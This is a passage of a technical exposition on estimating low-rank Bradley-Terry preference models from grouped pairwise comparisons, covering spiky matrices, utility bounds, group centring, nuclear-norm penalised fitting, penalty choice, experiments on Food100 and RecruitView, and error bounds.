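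Here are two example matrices for 100 people and 100 items in a single group. In the first, one person has a favourite item with utility 5, and her other 99 utilities are $-5/99$ so that her row is centred. Everyone else is indifferent between all the items, so the rest of the entries are zero. The ratio for this matrix is close to 100. In the second matrix, everyone gives half of the items a utility of 5 and the other half a utility of −5.

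| | One person has one favourite | Everyone splits the items in half |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 5 | 5 |
| Dynamic range | 5.05 | 10 |
| Spikiness ratio | 99.5 | 1 |

Both matrices have rank 1 and the same $\alpha$, but they are hard to estimate for different reasons. A sample may never include the one unusual entry of the first matrix. In the second, about half of all comparisons are between items 10 units apart, and their outcomes are almost certain.

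### Utilities that the sample misses

Suppose each comparison draws a person and a pair of items uniformly at random. It involves the first matrix's unusual entry only if it draws the right person, which has probability 1/100, and a pair that contains her favourite, which has probability 2/100. The chance that 3,000 comparisons all miss the entry is therefore

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000}\approx 0.55.$$

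Suppose the utilities of 100 users for 100 items form a matrix that is zero except for one large entry. If no comparison involves that entry, the data look exactly as they would if nobody had any preferences. Low rank doesn't help, even though a rank-1 matrix of this size has only 199 free parameters. It takes about 15,000 random comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing the entry, which is more comparisons than the matrix has entries. *A Unified Computational and Statistical Framework for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2016) makes the general point that some low-rank matrices are so spiky that nobody can recover them without sampling the whole matrix.

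Negahban and Wainwright make this precise for the related problem of filling in a matrix from noisy observations of single entries. They prove that a random sample of $n$ entries captures a fixed share of a matrix's size if the matrix is not too spiky and its rank is not too high. A spikier matrix must have a lower rank for the same $n$. For a $d\times d$ matrix with a single non-zero entry, their theorem is useful only when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$.

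*A Universal Variance Reduction-Based Catalyst for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2017) states that a matrix's largest entry equals its spikiness ratio times its root-mean-square entry. Capping the largest entry therefore caps the ratio among matrices with the same root-mean-square entry, but not in general. The limit $\alpha\le 5$ alone still allows the matrix with one favourite, whose root-mean-square entry is only 0.05.

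The guarantee still holds because it applies to the error averaged over the matrix. If the estimate misses an entry of size 5 among 10,000 entries, it adds only $25/10{,}000=0.0025$ to the mean squared error. The proof by Negahban and colleagues considers two cases. In the first, the error matrix is spread out enough for the sample to detect it. In the second, it is too spiky to detect, but its total size must be small because the limit keeps every entry from exceeding $2\alpha$. Since the guarantee covers only the average, the estimate of any one person's taste for any one item may still be far off.

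An older way to exclude troublesome matrices is to require incoherence, which means roughly that no hidden feature belongs to just a few people or items. Negahban and Wainwright show that this can be too strict. Adding a small amount to one entry of a well-spread matrix can create a new hidden feature confined to that entry. The new matrix then violates incoherence, although the change is too small to matter. It still satisfies their spikiness condition, but that condition guarantees only approximate recovery. Two matrices that differ slightly in one entry will usually produce identical observations, so some error may remain even without noise.

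### Large gaps are hard to measure

Large utilities cause trouble even when the sample covers every entry. The curvature of the log-likelihood in a utility gap $x$, ignoring its sign, is

$$\psi(x)=\frac{e^x}{(1+e^x)^2}=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

$\psi(x)$ is highest at $x=0$, where it equals 1/4, and falls roughly as $e^{-|x|}$ for large gaps. With $n$ direct comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately $1/\sqrt{n\,\psi(x)}$ when $n$ is large. The table shows how many comparisons reduce the standard error to 0.5.

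| True gap | Chance that the better item wins | Curvature $\psi$ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 602 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When one item is much better than the other, almost all the information about the gap in their utilities comes from upsets, in which the worse item wins. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about four upsets. An upset happens about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a gap of 10.

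The bound $\alpha$ sets a floor under the curvature. If no entry exceeds $\alpha$ in absolute value, no gap exceeds $2\alpha$, so the curvature is at least $\psi(2\alpha)$. This holds for the true matrix, for the estimate, and for every matrix on the straight line between them. Negahban and colleagues use this to show that a matrix far from the truth must have a noticeably worse likelihood, unless the sample misses the difference. The cost is a factor of

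$$\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}=e^{2\alpha}+2+e^{-2\alpha}$$

in their error bound. Shah and colleagues use the same device for a broader class of models with one shared list of utilities. They assume a known limit $B$ on the centred utilities and require a minimum curvature for all gaps between $-2B$ and $2B$.

Shah and colleagues also prove that such a limit is necessary, because the worst-case error is infinite if the utilities can be arbitrarily large. If two items' utilities differ by 20, the chance that the worse item wins even once in 1,000 comparisons is about two in a million. With a gap of 40, the better item also almost always wins every comparison, so any estimate based on those data must be wrong by at least 10 for one of the two gaps. The same argument with gaps of 2,000 and 4,000 gives an error of at least 1,000.

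An error in estimating a large utility gap may still have little effect on predicted choices. Mistaking a gap of 5 for a gap of 6 changes the predicted probability from 0.9933 to 0.9975, while mistaking a gap of 0 for a gap of 1 changes it from 0.5 to 0.731. The exponential dependence on the size of the utilities therefore matters mainly for measuring utilities, and much less for predicting comparisons like those already made.

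### Items that always win

The bound also keeps the estimates finite when an item wins every comparison. Ford's condition for finite estimates in the Bradley-Terry model requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. Equivalently, however one divides the items into two non-empty sets, some item in the first set must have beaten an item in the second. In graph terms, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can travel along the arrows from any item to any other.

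When no comparisons link two sets of items, the likelihood can either have many equally good maxima or keep rising without reaching one. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) concludes that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist in this situation, and Bong and Rinaldo also use this phrase for separate groups, but only the second case lacks a maximum. Centring the utilities within each group selects one of the equally good maxima in the first case, because the likelihood is a product of one factor for each group. The centred estimate is finite and unique exactly when every group is strongly connected on its own.

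Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to tell the two problems apart. For each pair of items, check whether a chain of wins runs in each direction:

- If chains run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain runs only from $i$ to $j$, the fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is 1.
- If no chain runs either way, the fitted probability is arbitrary.

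Suppose that in the running example Car A wins all its comparisons, while Cars B and C each win some against the other. The model then gives A a probability of 1 against each of them and puts a finite gap between B and C. More comparisons of the same pairs will eventually produce a loss for A. Every pair of a car and a phone is arbitrary, and a pair inside a group can be too. If A beats both B and C, and B and C are never compared, then the pair B and C is arbitrary because no chain of wins leads from B to C or from C to B. More comparisons of the same pairs help in this case, since A will eventually lose one, but they don't help with cars and phones.

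Butler and Whelan recommend this check before fitting. They note that an iterative fitting procedure that reaches its step limit usually does so because some estimates are not finite.

The true utility gaps between the three cars are 1, 1 and 2. With three comparisons of each pair, the estimates have a 43% chance of not all being finite. With ten comparisons of each pair, the chance falls to 2.4%.

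*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations* gives a general guarantee. If the comparison graph is connected and both items in every compared pair win at least once, the estimates are finite. When every compared pair meets at least $L$ times, the probability of this is at least

$$1-n(n-1)\left(\frac{e^R}{1+e^R}\right)^{L},$$

where $n$ is the number of items. For the cars at $L=10$ this is negative, so it guarantees nothing, although the true probability of finite estimates is 97.6%. At $L=50$ it guarantees 99%. The number of meetings that the formula demands grows roughly in proportion to $e^R$.

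Bong and Rinaldo prove a sharper result that also depends on which pairs are compared. They use a Laplacian that weights each compared pair by its share of the comparisons times $\psi$ of its true gap. This is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information an average comparison gives about the utilities. If its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at least $2\log(d)/n$, where $d$ is now the number of items and $n$ the number of comparisons, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$.

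With 1,000 items and one comparison of every pair, the theorem's condition holds whenever the dynamic range is at most about 4.25, and the chance of failure is then at most 6.3%. Ten comparisons of every pair raise the permitted range to about 6.6. Each tenfold increase in data adds only about $\log 10\approx 2.3$ to the range. The theorem is useless for small groups because its bound on the chance of failure, $2/\sqrt d$, exceeds 1 for the three cars.

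If each person has separate utilities, there will often be too few comparisons per person to meet Ford's condition. For example, if 3,000 comparisons are split evenly among 100 people, each person makes 30. Linking 100 items in both directions takes at least 100 wins, so nobody's data can meet the condition. Without a low-rank assumption, a bound or a penalty, the estimates would be infinite for everyone.

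Bounding the utilities keeps their estimates finite, but the bound may also determine the estimates. Suppose that two cars make up a whole group and the first wins all ten comparisons. Under the limit $\alpha=1$, the estimated gap between their utilities is exactly 2, the largest the limit allows, although we can infer from the data only that the gap is probably large. Bong and Rinaldo object that analysts rarely know a suitable limit in advance. A limit that is too low excludes the true utilities, and one that is too high makes the guarantee very weak.

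Negahban and colleagues do not enforce the limit in their experiments, because nobody knows $\alpha$ in practice. Their method also penalises large matrices, which keeps the estimates finite. If the penalty for the two cars is $\lambda$ times their gap, the average loss plus the penalty is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\lambda\Delta$, which is smallest when $\sigma(-\Delta)=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the estimated gap is $\log 19\approx 2.94$. This estimate depends on the chosen penalty, just as the earlier one depended on the chosen bound.

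### Why centring comes first

A bound on the utilities is informative only after group centring. The table applies three conventions to the running example.

| | Raw utilities | Centred over all six items | Centred in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2, 1, 0 | −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Phones | 5, 4, 3 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Largest absolute entry | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Curvature factor, $1/\psi$ of twice that entry | 22,028 | 150 | 9.5 |
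| Largest gap between items she compares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The choices, and so the difficulty of learning from them, are the same in all three columns. Yet poorly chosen offsets make the curvature factor more than 2,000 times as large, and larger offsets can increase it without limit. For example, adding 100 to every phone's utility raises the largest raw entry to 105 and the factor to about $e^{210}$.

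After group centring, $\alpha$ follows the gaps within the groups closely. Let $R_g$ be the largest gap between two items in the same group for any one person. Both items have centred utilities of at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, so $R_g\le 2\alpha$. Each group's average also lies between its lowest and highest utility, so no item is further than $R_g$ from it. Therefore

$$\frac{R_g}{2}\le\alpha\le R_g.$$

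Centring over all items gives no such link, because the largest entry then also reflects the difference between the average car and the average phone. The overall dynamic range has the same problem. Here it is 5, the gap between Phone X and Car C, two items that nobody compares.

Group centring does not remove every irrelevant gap. Two items can be in the same group because a chain of comparisons between closer items links them, even if their utilities are far apart and they are never compared directly. That gap still enters $\alpha$.

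### How fast the error grows with alpha

Negahban and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their estimate that is proportional to $\alpha+1/\psi(2\alpha)$. The first term comes from errors that the sample misses and the second from the flat likelihood. The sum is 10.5 at $\alpha=1$ and about 22,000 at $\alpha=5$. They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method, which is proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$ when the sample is large. The factor in the upper bound is 29 times the factor in the lower bound at $\alpha=1$ and 3.3 million times at $\alpha=5$. Their claim that the method is optimal up to a logarithmic factor therefore holds only if $\alpha$ is treated as a constant.

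The lower bound's dependence on $\alpha$ cannot be right, because raising $\alpha$ enlarges the set of possible matrices and so cannot make the worst case easier. Negahban and colleagues also question the upper bound. They call its exponential growth a likely weakness of the analysis and report that the error grows at most linearly in simulations.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The cited simulation uses rankings of several items, not pairwise comparisons, and a ranking includes many pairs of items with similar utilities, which are the most informative pairs. Also, even an estimate that ignores the data and sets every utility to zero has an error proportional to $\alpha$, because doubling every utility doubles the error. Linear growth at a fixed sample size therefore does not show how many comparisons a given accuracy requires.

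In some designs the exponential cost is real. Take a group of two items with utilities $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. Their gap is $2\alpha$, and with enough comparisons its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\psi(2\alpha)}}\approx\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\sqrt n}.$$

This grows exponentially, but only as $e^{\alpha}$, the square root of the $e^{2\alpha}$ in the upper bound. At $\alpha=5$ the numerator is 148, compared with 22,000 in the upper bound.

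A chain of intermediate items can greatly reduce the variance of the estimated gap between two distant items. For example, two items might be 10 units apart, with nine others between them at intervals of 1. If $n$ comparisons are divided equally among the ten neighbouring pairs, the sum of the estimated gaps has a variance of about $509/n$, compared with $22{,}028/n$ when all $n$ comparisons are between the two end items. The dynamic range is 10 in both cases, but the chain only compares items close enough for the outcome to be uncertain.

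Bong and Rinaldo's error bound reflects this advantage. It applies to the Bradley-Terry model on a connected graph and does not require a known limit on the utilities. In place of the dynamic range, it uses a number $\kappa$ that depends only on the utility gaps between compared items. This number is at most $1/\psi$ evaluated at the largest such gap, which for the cars is 9.5 under every choice of offset. However, the theorem measures error on a scale where a large error $x$ counts as roughly $\sqrt{|x|}$.

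They illustrate the gain with $d$ items whose utilities are evenly spaced from about $-B$ to $B$, where people compare only items within $W$ places of each other. Shah and colleagues' earlier bound on the squared error contains the factor $e^{4B}$, while their own bound contains $e^{4BW/d}$. With 100 items, $B=5$ and $W=10$, these factors are about 485 million and 7.4. In simulations with 100 items and five comparisons of each permitted pair, their bound followed the growth of the actual error much more closely than the earlier one did. They acknowledge that such a design needs some prior knowledge of the ranking, although it can arise when an organiser keeps matching players with similar current ratings.

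Limits on the range of utilities remain common in newer theory. For example, Han and colleagues' 2026 analysis of general comparison graphs relies on a fixed limit. One step of their proof shows that, when there are many items, the dynamic range stays below that limit everywhere on a path from the true utilities to an approximation of the estimate.

The same problem arises in RLHF, where the scale of the reward is called $R_{\max}$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) studies online methods, which collect new comparisons as the language model learns. In all the earlier guarantees it reviews for a common family of these methods, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$. The paper calls this a serious limitation because people often prefer one response almost every time, which implies a large reward gap. Earlier researchers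 had conjectured that the exponential growth might be unavoidable. The paper presents what it describes as the first algorithm that avoids it, and argues that the growth is a flaw in the older algorithms themselves that a better analysis would not remove.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that later work avoids the exponential term by optimising preference regret, which measures how much less often people prefer a model's responses than those of a better model, regardless of the size of the reward gap. This fits the earlier distinction between utilities and probabilities, since an error in a large gap barely changes the probability of winning. These results do not directly improve the guarantees for a fixed data set, because an online algorithm can look for informative comparisons, while a model fitted to old comparisons is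 limited to the gaps they contain.

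## Fitting the model to grouped comparisons

When every person has a separate row of utilities, maximum likelihood alone overfits, because most people make far fewer comparisons than there are items. Negahban and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours low-rank matrices. Their estimate solves

$$\hat\Theta\in\arg\min_{\Theta\in\Omega_\alpha}\;-\mathcal{L}(\Theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\Theta L^{1/2}\rVert_{\text{nuc}}.$$

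The first term is the negative log-likelihood, and $\lambda>0$ sets the weight of the penalty. As before, $\Omega_\alpha$ is the set of group-centred matrices whose entries stay within the bound $\alpha$. The matrix $L^{1/2}$ has the same eigenvectors as the graph Laplacian $L$, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of those of $L$.

### The nuclear norm

The nuclear norm of a matrix, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{\text{nuc}}$, is the sum of its singular values. With this penalty the whole problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Penalising the rank would be more direct, but the resulting problem is notoriously hard to solve.

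Suppose one matrix has singular values 5 and 0, and another has 4 and 3. Both have a Frobenius norm of 5, but their nuclear norms are 5 and 7, so the penalty favours the rank-1 matrix. The penalty can also remove weak features completely. Reducing a singular value by a small amount lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ times that amount, however small the singular value already is, so a feature remains only if it improves the likelihood by more than that. A penalty on squared singular values would shrink every feature but usually remove none, because the reduction in the penalty vanishes as the singular value approaches zero.

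The penalty also connects the groups. Suppose the car utilities and the phone utilities each form a rank-1 block with singular value $s$. If the same customer trait drives both, the combined matrix has one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt2\,s\approx1.41s$. If two unrelated traits drive them, it has two that sum to $2s$. The penalty is therefore smaller when one trait accounts for choices in both groups. Fitting the groups separately would lose this advantage.

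### Why the penalty includes the Laplacian

In the running example, $L$ equals one quarter of the centring matrix $\Pi$. For a centred matrix, the penalty is therefore half the ordinary nuclear norm, and the Laplacian only changes the scale of $\lambda$. The weighting matters when people compare some items much more often than others.

The reason for weighting comes from research on matrix completion, which fills in a matrix from a sample of its entries. *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (Foygel, Shamir and colleagues, 2011) reviews how many entries are needed to complete an $n\times n$ matrix with the ordinary nuclear norm. About $n\log n$ are enough under uniform sampling, but uneven sampling requires somewhere between $n^{4/3}$ and $n^{3/2}$ in the worst case. Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Nathan Srebro proposed weighting each row and column by how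 often it appears in the sample. According to *Matrix reconstruction with the local max norm* (2012), this is meant to reduce overfitting on the rows and columns that appear most often. The Laplacian has a similar effect for comparisons, but it also depends on which items people compare with each other.

Adding an offset to a group changes neither the likelihood nor the weighted penalty, because $Lg_k=0$, and hence $L^{1/2}g_k=0$, for every group. The constraint therefore has to centre the matrix. Centring never increases an ordinary nuclear norm, so that penalty could favour the centred matrix without any constraint, and a reader might think that the data had determined the offsets.

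### What the weighted error measures

The theory measures errors with the Laplacian too. Let $E=\hat\Theta-\Theta$ be the error matrix. Applying the formula for $v^\top Lv$ to each row gives

$$\frac{1}{d_1}\lVert EL^{1/2}\rVert_F^2=\frac{1}{d_1}\sum_{i=1}^{d_1}\sum_{j<k}P_{jk}\,(E_{ij}-E_{ik})^2 .$$

The difference $E_{ij}-E_{ik}$ is the error in person $i$'s utility gap between items $j$ and $k$. The next comparison involves these two items with probability $2P_{jk}$, and every person is equally likely to make it. The right-hand side is therefore half the expected squared error in the utility gap for a randomly drawn comparison. Negahban and colleagues report the square root of the right-hand side, and multiplying that by $\sqrt2$ gives the root-mean-square error in the utility gap.

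Suppose the estimates for the cars in the running example are 1.3, 0 and −1.3 instead of 1, 0 and −1, and those for the phones are exact. The gaps between cars are then off by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, and the three gaps between phones are correct. The average squared error over the six pairs is 0.09, so the root-mean-square error in a gap is 0.3 and the weighted error is $\sqrt{0.045}\approx0.21$.

Adding 100 to every phone's utility would leave this error unchanged, because the offset cancels from every gap between phones. The weighted error can therefore be zero whatever the model predicts for a phone against a car. The measure also gives little weight to rare comparisons inside a group. If one pair, with probability 1/1,000, is the only link between two halves of a group, an estimate could shift every utility in one half by 3, making every gap between the halves wrong by 3, and still have a squared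 weighted error of only $\tfrac12\times\tfrac{9}{1{,}000}=0.0045$.

### The algorithm

Negahban and colleagues solve the problem by proximal gradient descent, which alternates between improving the likelihood and reducing the penalty. They work with $\Phi=\Theta L^{1/2}$, so the penalty becomes the ordinary nuclear norm of $\Phi$. They convert $\Phi$ back to $\Theta$ using $L^{-1/2}$, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of $L^{1/2}$ and leaves the others at zero.

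1. Start with $\Phi=0$, so that every predicted probability is 0.5.
2. Take a gradient step of size $\eta$ to get $\tilde\Phi=\Phi+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\Phi L^{-1/2})\,L^{-1/2}$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $\tilde\Phi=M\Gamma N^\top$, where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values.
4. Subtract $\eta\lambda$ from each singular value, set any negative result to zero, and multiply the three matrices together to get the new $\Phi$.
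5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $\Phi$ stops changing, then compute $\hat\Theta=\Phi L^{-1/2}$.

In the gradient update, each comparison raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's, both in proportion to $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the current model gave to the person's choice. Surprising choices therefore have the most influence. The sign needs care in an implementation, because the paper first defines $\mathcal{L}$ as the log-likelihood but its update subtracts $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, which is correct only if $\mathcal{L}$ there means the negative log-likelihood.

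In step 4, if $\eta\lambda=0.1$ and the singular values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, the new values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the rank falls from 3 to 2. This shrinkage gives the matrix $X$ that exactly minimises $\tfrac12\lVert X-\tilde\Phi\rVert_F^2+\eta\lambda\lVert X\rVert_{\text{nuc}}$.

We can fit the model to the one person in the running example, with unlimited data on all six pairs, $\lambda=0.05$ and a fixed step size of 2. Her $\Phi$ is a single row, so its only singular value is its length. The first gradient step gives a length of 0.816, and shrinkage reduces it to 0.716. Converting $\Phi$ back to utilities gives 0.72, 0 and −0.72 for the cars, and the same for the phones. The highest utility is 0.79 after the second iteration and 0.82 after the third, and it converges to 0.83, while the true value is 1. The penalty therefore makes the predicted probabilities too close to 1/2, and the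 model predicts that Car A beats Car C with probability 0.840 instead of 0.881.

Starting at zero keeps every iterate centred, as it does without a penalty, because each row of the gradient sums to zero within every group. Multiplying by $L^{-1/2}$ preserves this, and so does the shrinkage, because the rows of the new $\Phi$ are combinations of the rows of $\tilde\Phi$.

### Step size and stopping

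With unlimited data, the curvature of the negative log-likelihood as a function of $\Phi$ is at most $1/(2d_1)$, because $\psi$ never exceeds 1/4. A fixed step size of $2d_1$ would then never overshoot. A real sample is less even, and Negahban and colleagues report that convergence can be much slower on some graphs. They speed it up with the Barzilai–Borwein rule, which estimates the curvature from the last two iterates. Let $S$ be the latest change in $\Phi$ and $Y$ the resulting change in the gradient of the negative log-likelihood. In its standard form, the rule alternates between

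$$\eta=\frac{\langle S,S\rangle}{\langle S,Y\rangle}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\eta=\frac{\langle S,Y\rangle}{\langle Y,Y\rangle},$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If there were only one number to estimate, both formulas would give the change in position divided by the change in slope, which is the inverse of the curvature. The first iteration has no previous change to use, so it needs a step size of its own.

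The fitting stops when an upper bound on the violation of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold exactly at a minimum, falls below $10^{-5}$. These conditions require that no singular value of the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to $\Phi$ exceed $\lambda$, and that the gradient exactly balance the penalty along every feature the estimate retains. In the example with one person, the length of the gradient falls from 0.408 at the start to 0.05, the value of $\lambda$.

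The slowest step is usually the singular value decomposition, which takes time of order $d_1d_2\min(d_1,d_2)$ in every iteration. Computing the square root of the Laplacian takes less time than one might expect, because $L$ has a separate block for each group and one can compute the square root block by block.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The guarantee of Negahban and colleagues uses

$$\lambda=8\sqrt2\,\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{s\log(2d)}{n}},\;\frac{\log(2d)}{n\sqrt{\gamma}}\right\},\qquad s=\max\left\{\frac{d_2-G}{d_1},\,1\right\},$$

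where $d$ is the average of $d_1$ and $d_2$, and $\gamma$ is the spectral gap, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $L$. The weight falls as the data grow, so the bias towards zero disappears in the limit.

The constant in the formula for $\lambda$ is far too large for most real data sets. If $\lambda$ is at least the largest singular value of the gradient at $\Phi=0$, the first iteration shrinks the estimate to zero, where it stays. With unlimited data, that singular value can't exceed $1/\sqrt{2d_1}$, whatever people prefer. For one of the paper's simulations, with 360 people, 360 items and 16,384 comparisons, the formula gives $\lambda\approx0.227$. This is about six times the limit of 0.037, so the estimate would almost certainly be zero for everyone. The formula is much more useful for deciding how $\lambda$ should change with the sample size than for choosing its value.

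In practice, one can compute the largest singular value of the gradient at zero, try a series of smaller values for the weight $\lambda$, each half the previous one, and keep the one with the highest likelihood on held-out comparisons. The exact choice may matter little. In a simulation with 50 people and 50 items, Negahban and colleagues found that the error stayed about the same as $\lambda$ grew by a factor of 256, then rose. But the simulation used rankings of many items and the ordinary nuclear norm, so it is only indirect evidence for pairwise comparisons in groups.

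### When the sampling probabilities are unknown

The Laplacian in the penalty depends on $P$, the probability of each comparison, which analysts rarely know. Negahban and colleagues propose replacing $P$ with $\hat P$, the observed share of each comparison, which gives the empirical Laplacian $\hat L$.

They tested this with 300 simulated people and 300 items, using rank-4 utilities and $\alpha=5$, on four comparison graphs that ranged from well linked to weakly linked. The empirical and true Laplacians gave practically the same weighted error on each graph. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. All the items were in one group and the utilities were random, so the two sides of a weak link had similar averages, and an estimate that ignored the link would have lost little accuracy.

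Work on matrix completion suggests that observed frequencies may be better than the true ones. In *Matrix reconstruction with the local max norm*, Foygel and colleagues report experiments where observed frequencies gave a lower error even when the true sampling was uniform.

Either kind of weighting can allow large errors in rarely sampled entries, because it barely penalizes them. Foygel and colleagues give an example in which the true matrix is zero and one entry, alone in its row and column, has probability $1/s$ of appearing in each of $s$ observations. The entry is missing from the sample more than a quarter of the time, and the fit can then give it the value $s$ with a weighted penalty of only 1. They propose averaging the sampling frequencies with uniform ones, so that no row or column has a weight near zero.

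For comparisons, the same remedy would average $\hat P$ with a uniform distribution over pairs within the same group. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested this. If the distribution also included pairs of a car and a phone, the penalty would depend on the offsets, and the fit would choose them without any evidence from the data.

### The Food100 experiment

Negahban and colleagues tried the estimator on Food100, a data set of 250,320 human judgements about 100 pictures of dishes. Each judgement is a triplet, which records that a person found dish $a$ more similar in taste to dish $b$ than to dish $c$. Each row of the utility matrix stands for a reference dish $a$ and the columns stand for the dishes that people compare with it, so all the annotators share one matrix.

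They fitted three models to part of the data and computed the average log-likelihood of the rest:

| Model | Restriction on the matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-norm estimator | Penalty on $\Theta\hat L^{1/2}$ | Highest held-out likelihood, with the largest lead when training data were scarce |
| Unpenalised maximum likelihood | None ($\lambda=0$) | Higher likelihood on the training data, lower on the held-out data |
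| Plackett–Luce model | One utility per dish, whatever the reference dish | Lower held-out likelihood than the nuclear-norm estimator |

The second model overfitted. The held-out likelihood of the nuclear-norm estimator barely changed as the training set shrank, which the paper takes as evidence that the data have low rank. In a two-dimensional map of the fitted columns, desserts lay apart from the other dishes, and meat dishes and salads formed separate clusters.

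With all the data, the penalty weight was about 0.00003, while the theorem's formula gives about 0.05. The paper doesn't explain how the smaller value was chosen.

The win over the Plackett–Luce model is unsurprising because a model with one utility per dish cannot represent similarity. Given any two dishes, it must predict that the same one is closer to a cheesecake and to a steak. The comparison with unpenalised maximum likelihood is more informative, but it shows only that some low-rank penalty helps. The experiment does not include a fit with the ordinary nuclear norm, so it does not test whether the Laplacian weighting itself helps.

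The judgements are not independent either. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, collected them by showing people a reference dish beside a grid of others and asking them to mark the most similar ones. Marking 4 dishes in a grid of 16 produces 48 triplets. They report 189,519 unique triplets out of 485,100 possible, so many of the 250,320 must be repeats if both counts describe the same collection. A random split would put triplets from the same screen, and some identical triplets, into both the training and the held-out data. This probably helps the unpenalised model most, because it is the best at memorising, so the penalised model's true lead may be larger than measured.

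Food100 also has no separated groups. The grids mixed dishes at random, and annotators compared desserts with salads, so the experiment doesn't show how well the estimator handles groups with no comparisons between them.

The gain from a low-rank penalty also varies with the data. Negahban and colleagues found that the Plackett–Luce model did as well as the penalised one on rankings of five candidates by 807 people polled during the 1997 Irish presidential election. On ratings of 100 jokes by 7,200 people, the Plackett–Luce model did better when training data were scarce and worse in most other cases.

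### Interview answers as separate groups

*RecruitView* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same type of estimator to comparisons that do fall into groups. The data set contains 2,011 video clips, each showing a person answering one of 76 interview questions. Clinical psychologists compared two answers to the same question and decided, for example, which speaker seemed more confident. They made about 27,310 judgements on 12 traits and skills. Each row of the utility matrix is a clip and each column is a trait or skill, so the Laplacian multiplies the matrix from the left.

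A question has about 26 clips on average. If the total counts each target separately, there are about 30 comparisons for each question and target. Linking all 26 clips takes at least 25 comparisons, and about 42 if the pairs are random. The clips for some questions may therefore have split into smaller groups for some targets, so the group search is worth running on the recorded comparisons.

Gupta and colleagues then train models to predict the scores from video, sound and text across all the questions. This treats a score of 1 on one question as equal to a score of 1 on another, which no comparison supports. The assumption is more reasonable here than it would be for cars and phones, because participants received one of 15 sets of questions at random, so the people answering different questions should be similar on average. Some questions may still make everyone look less confident, and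 centring would hide that.

### Checks on a fit

Several simple checks catch most of the mistakes described above:

- Check that $\hat L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as the recorded comparisons have groups. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) uses this match to show when a data set links all its items.
- Add up each person's fitted utilities within each group. A total that differs from zero by more than rounding error means that something in the code has broken the centring.
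- Run one more iteration with an ordinary step size. If the estimate moves noticeably, the algorithm stopped too early.
- Compare the held-out log-likelihood with that of a coin flip, $\log 0.5\approx-0.693$ per comparison, and with that of a model in which everyone shares the same utilities. If the second is as good, the data do not support separate utilities for each person.
- Keep judgements from the same screen or session on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.
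- Group the held-out comparisons by predicted probability. If items with a predicted chance of 0.8 win 90% of the time, the penalty has shrunk the gaps too much.
- Halve and double $\lambda$. The algorithm does not enforce the bound $\alpha$, so a large utility that changes a lot between these fits comes mostly from the penalty.
- Recompute every number that will go into a report with different offsets. Held-out comparisons can't reveal which numbers depend on the offsets, because they come from the same groups as the training data.

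## How many comparisons are needed and which pairs to compare

Before collecting data, one would like to know how many comparisons the estimator needs. Negahban and colleagues address this with an upper bound on its error and a lower bound on the error of any method. Both bounds concern the weighted error,

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_1}}\,\lVert(\hat\Theta-\Theta)L^{1/2}\rVert_F ,$$

where $\sqrt2\,W$ is the root-mean-square error in the utility gap for a randomly drawn comparison.

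### The upper bound

The theorem assumes that comparisons are independent, that every person is equally likely to make the next one, and that the pair comes from the probabilities in the comparison graph. The true matrix must lie in $\Omega_\alpha$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ must be at least the value given earlier. Then, with probability at least $1-1/(4d^3)$, where $d$ is the average of $d_1$ and $d_2$,

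$$W^2\le 36\,\lambda\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\right)\left(\sqrt{2rd_1}\;W+\sum_{j>r}\omega_j\right).$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th largest singular value of $\Theta L^{1/2}$. The bound holds for every $r$ from 1 to the smaller of $d_1$ and $d_2-G$, so we can choose the $r$ that makes it smallest. The part with $\sqrt{2rd_1}$ accounts for the error from estimating $r$ features, which grows with $r$. The sum measures what those $r$ features leave out, so it shrinks as $r$ grows.

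If the matrix has rank exactly $r$, the sum is zero, and dividing both sides by $W$ gives a bound on $W$ itself. With the smallest permitted $\lambda$ it becomes

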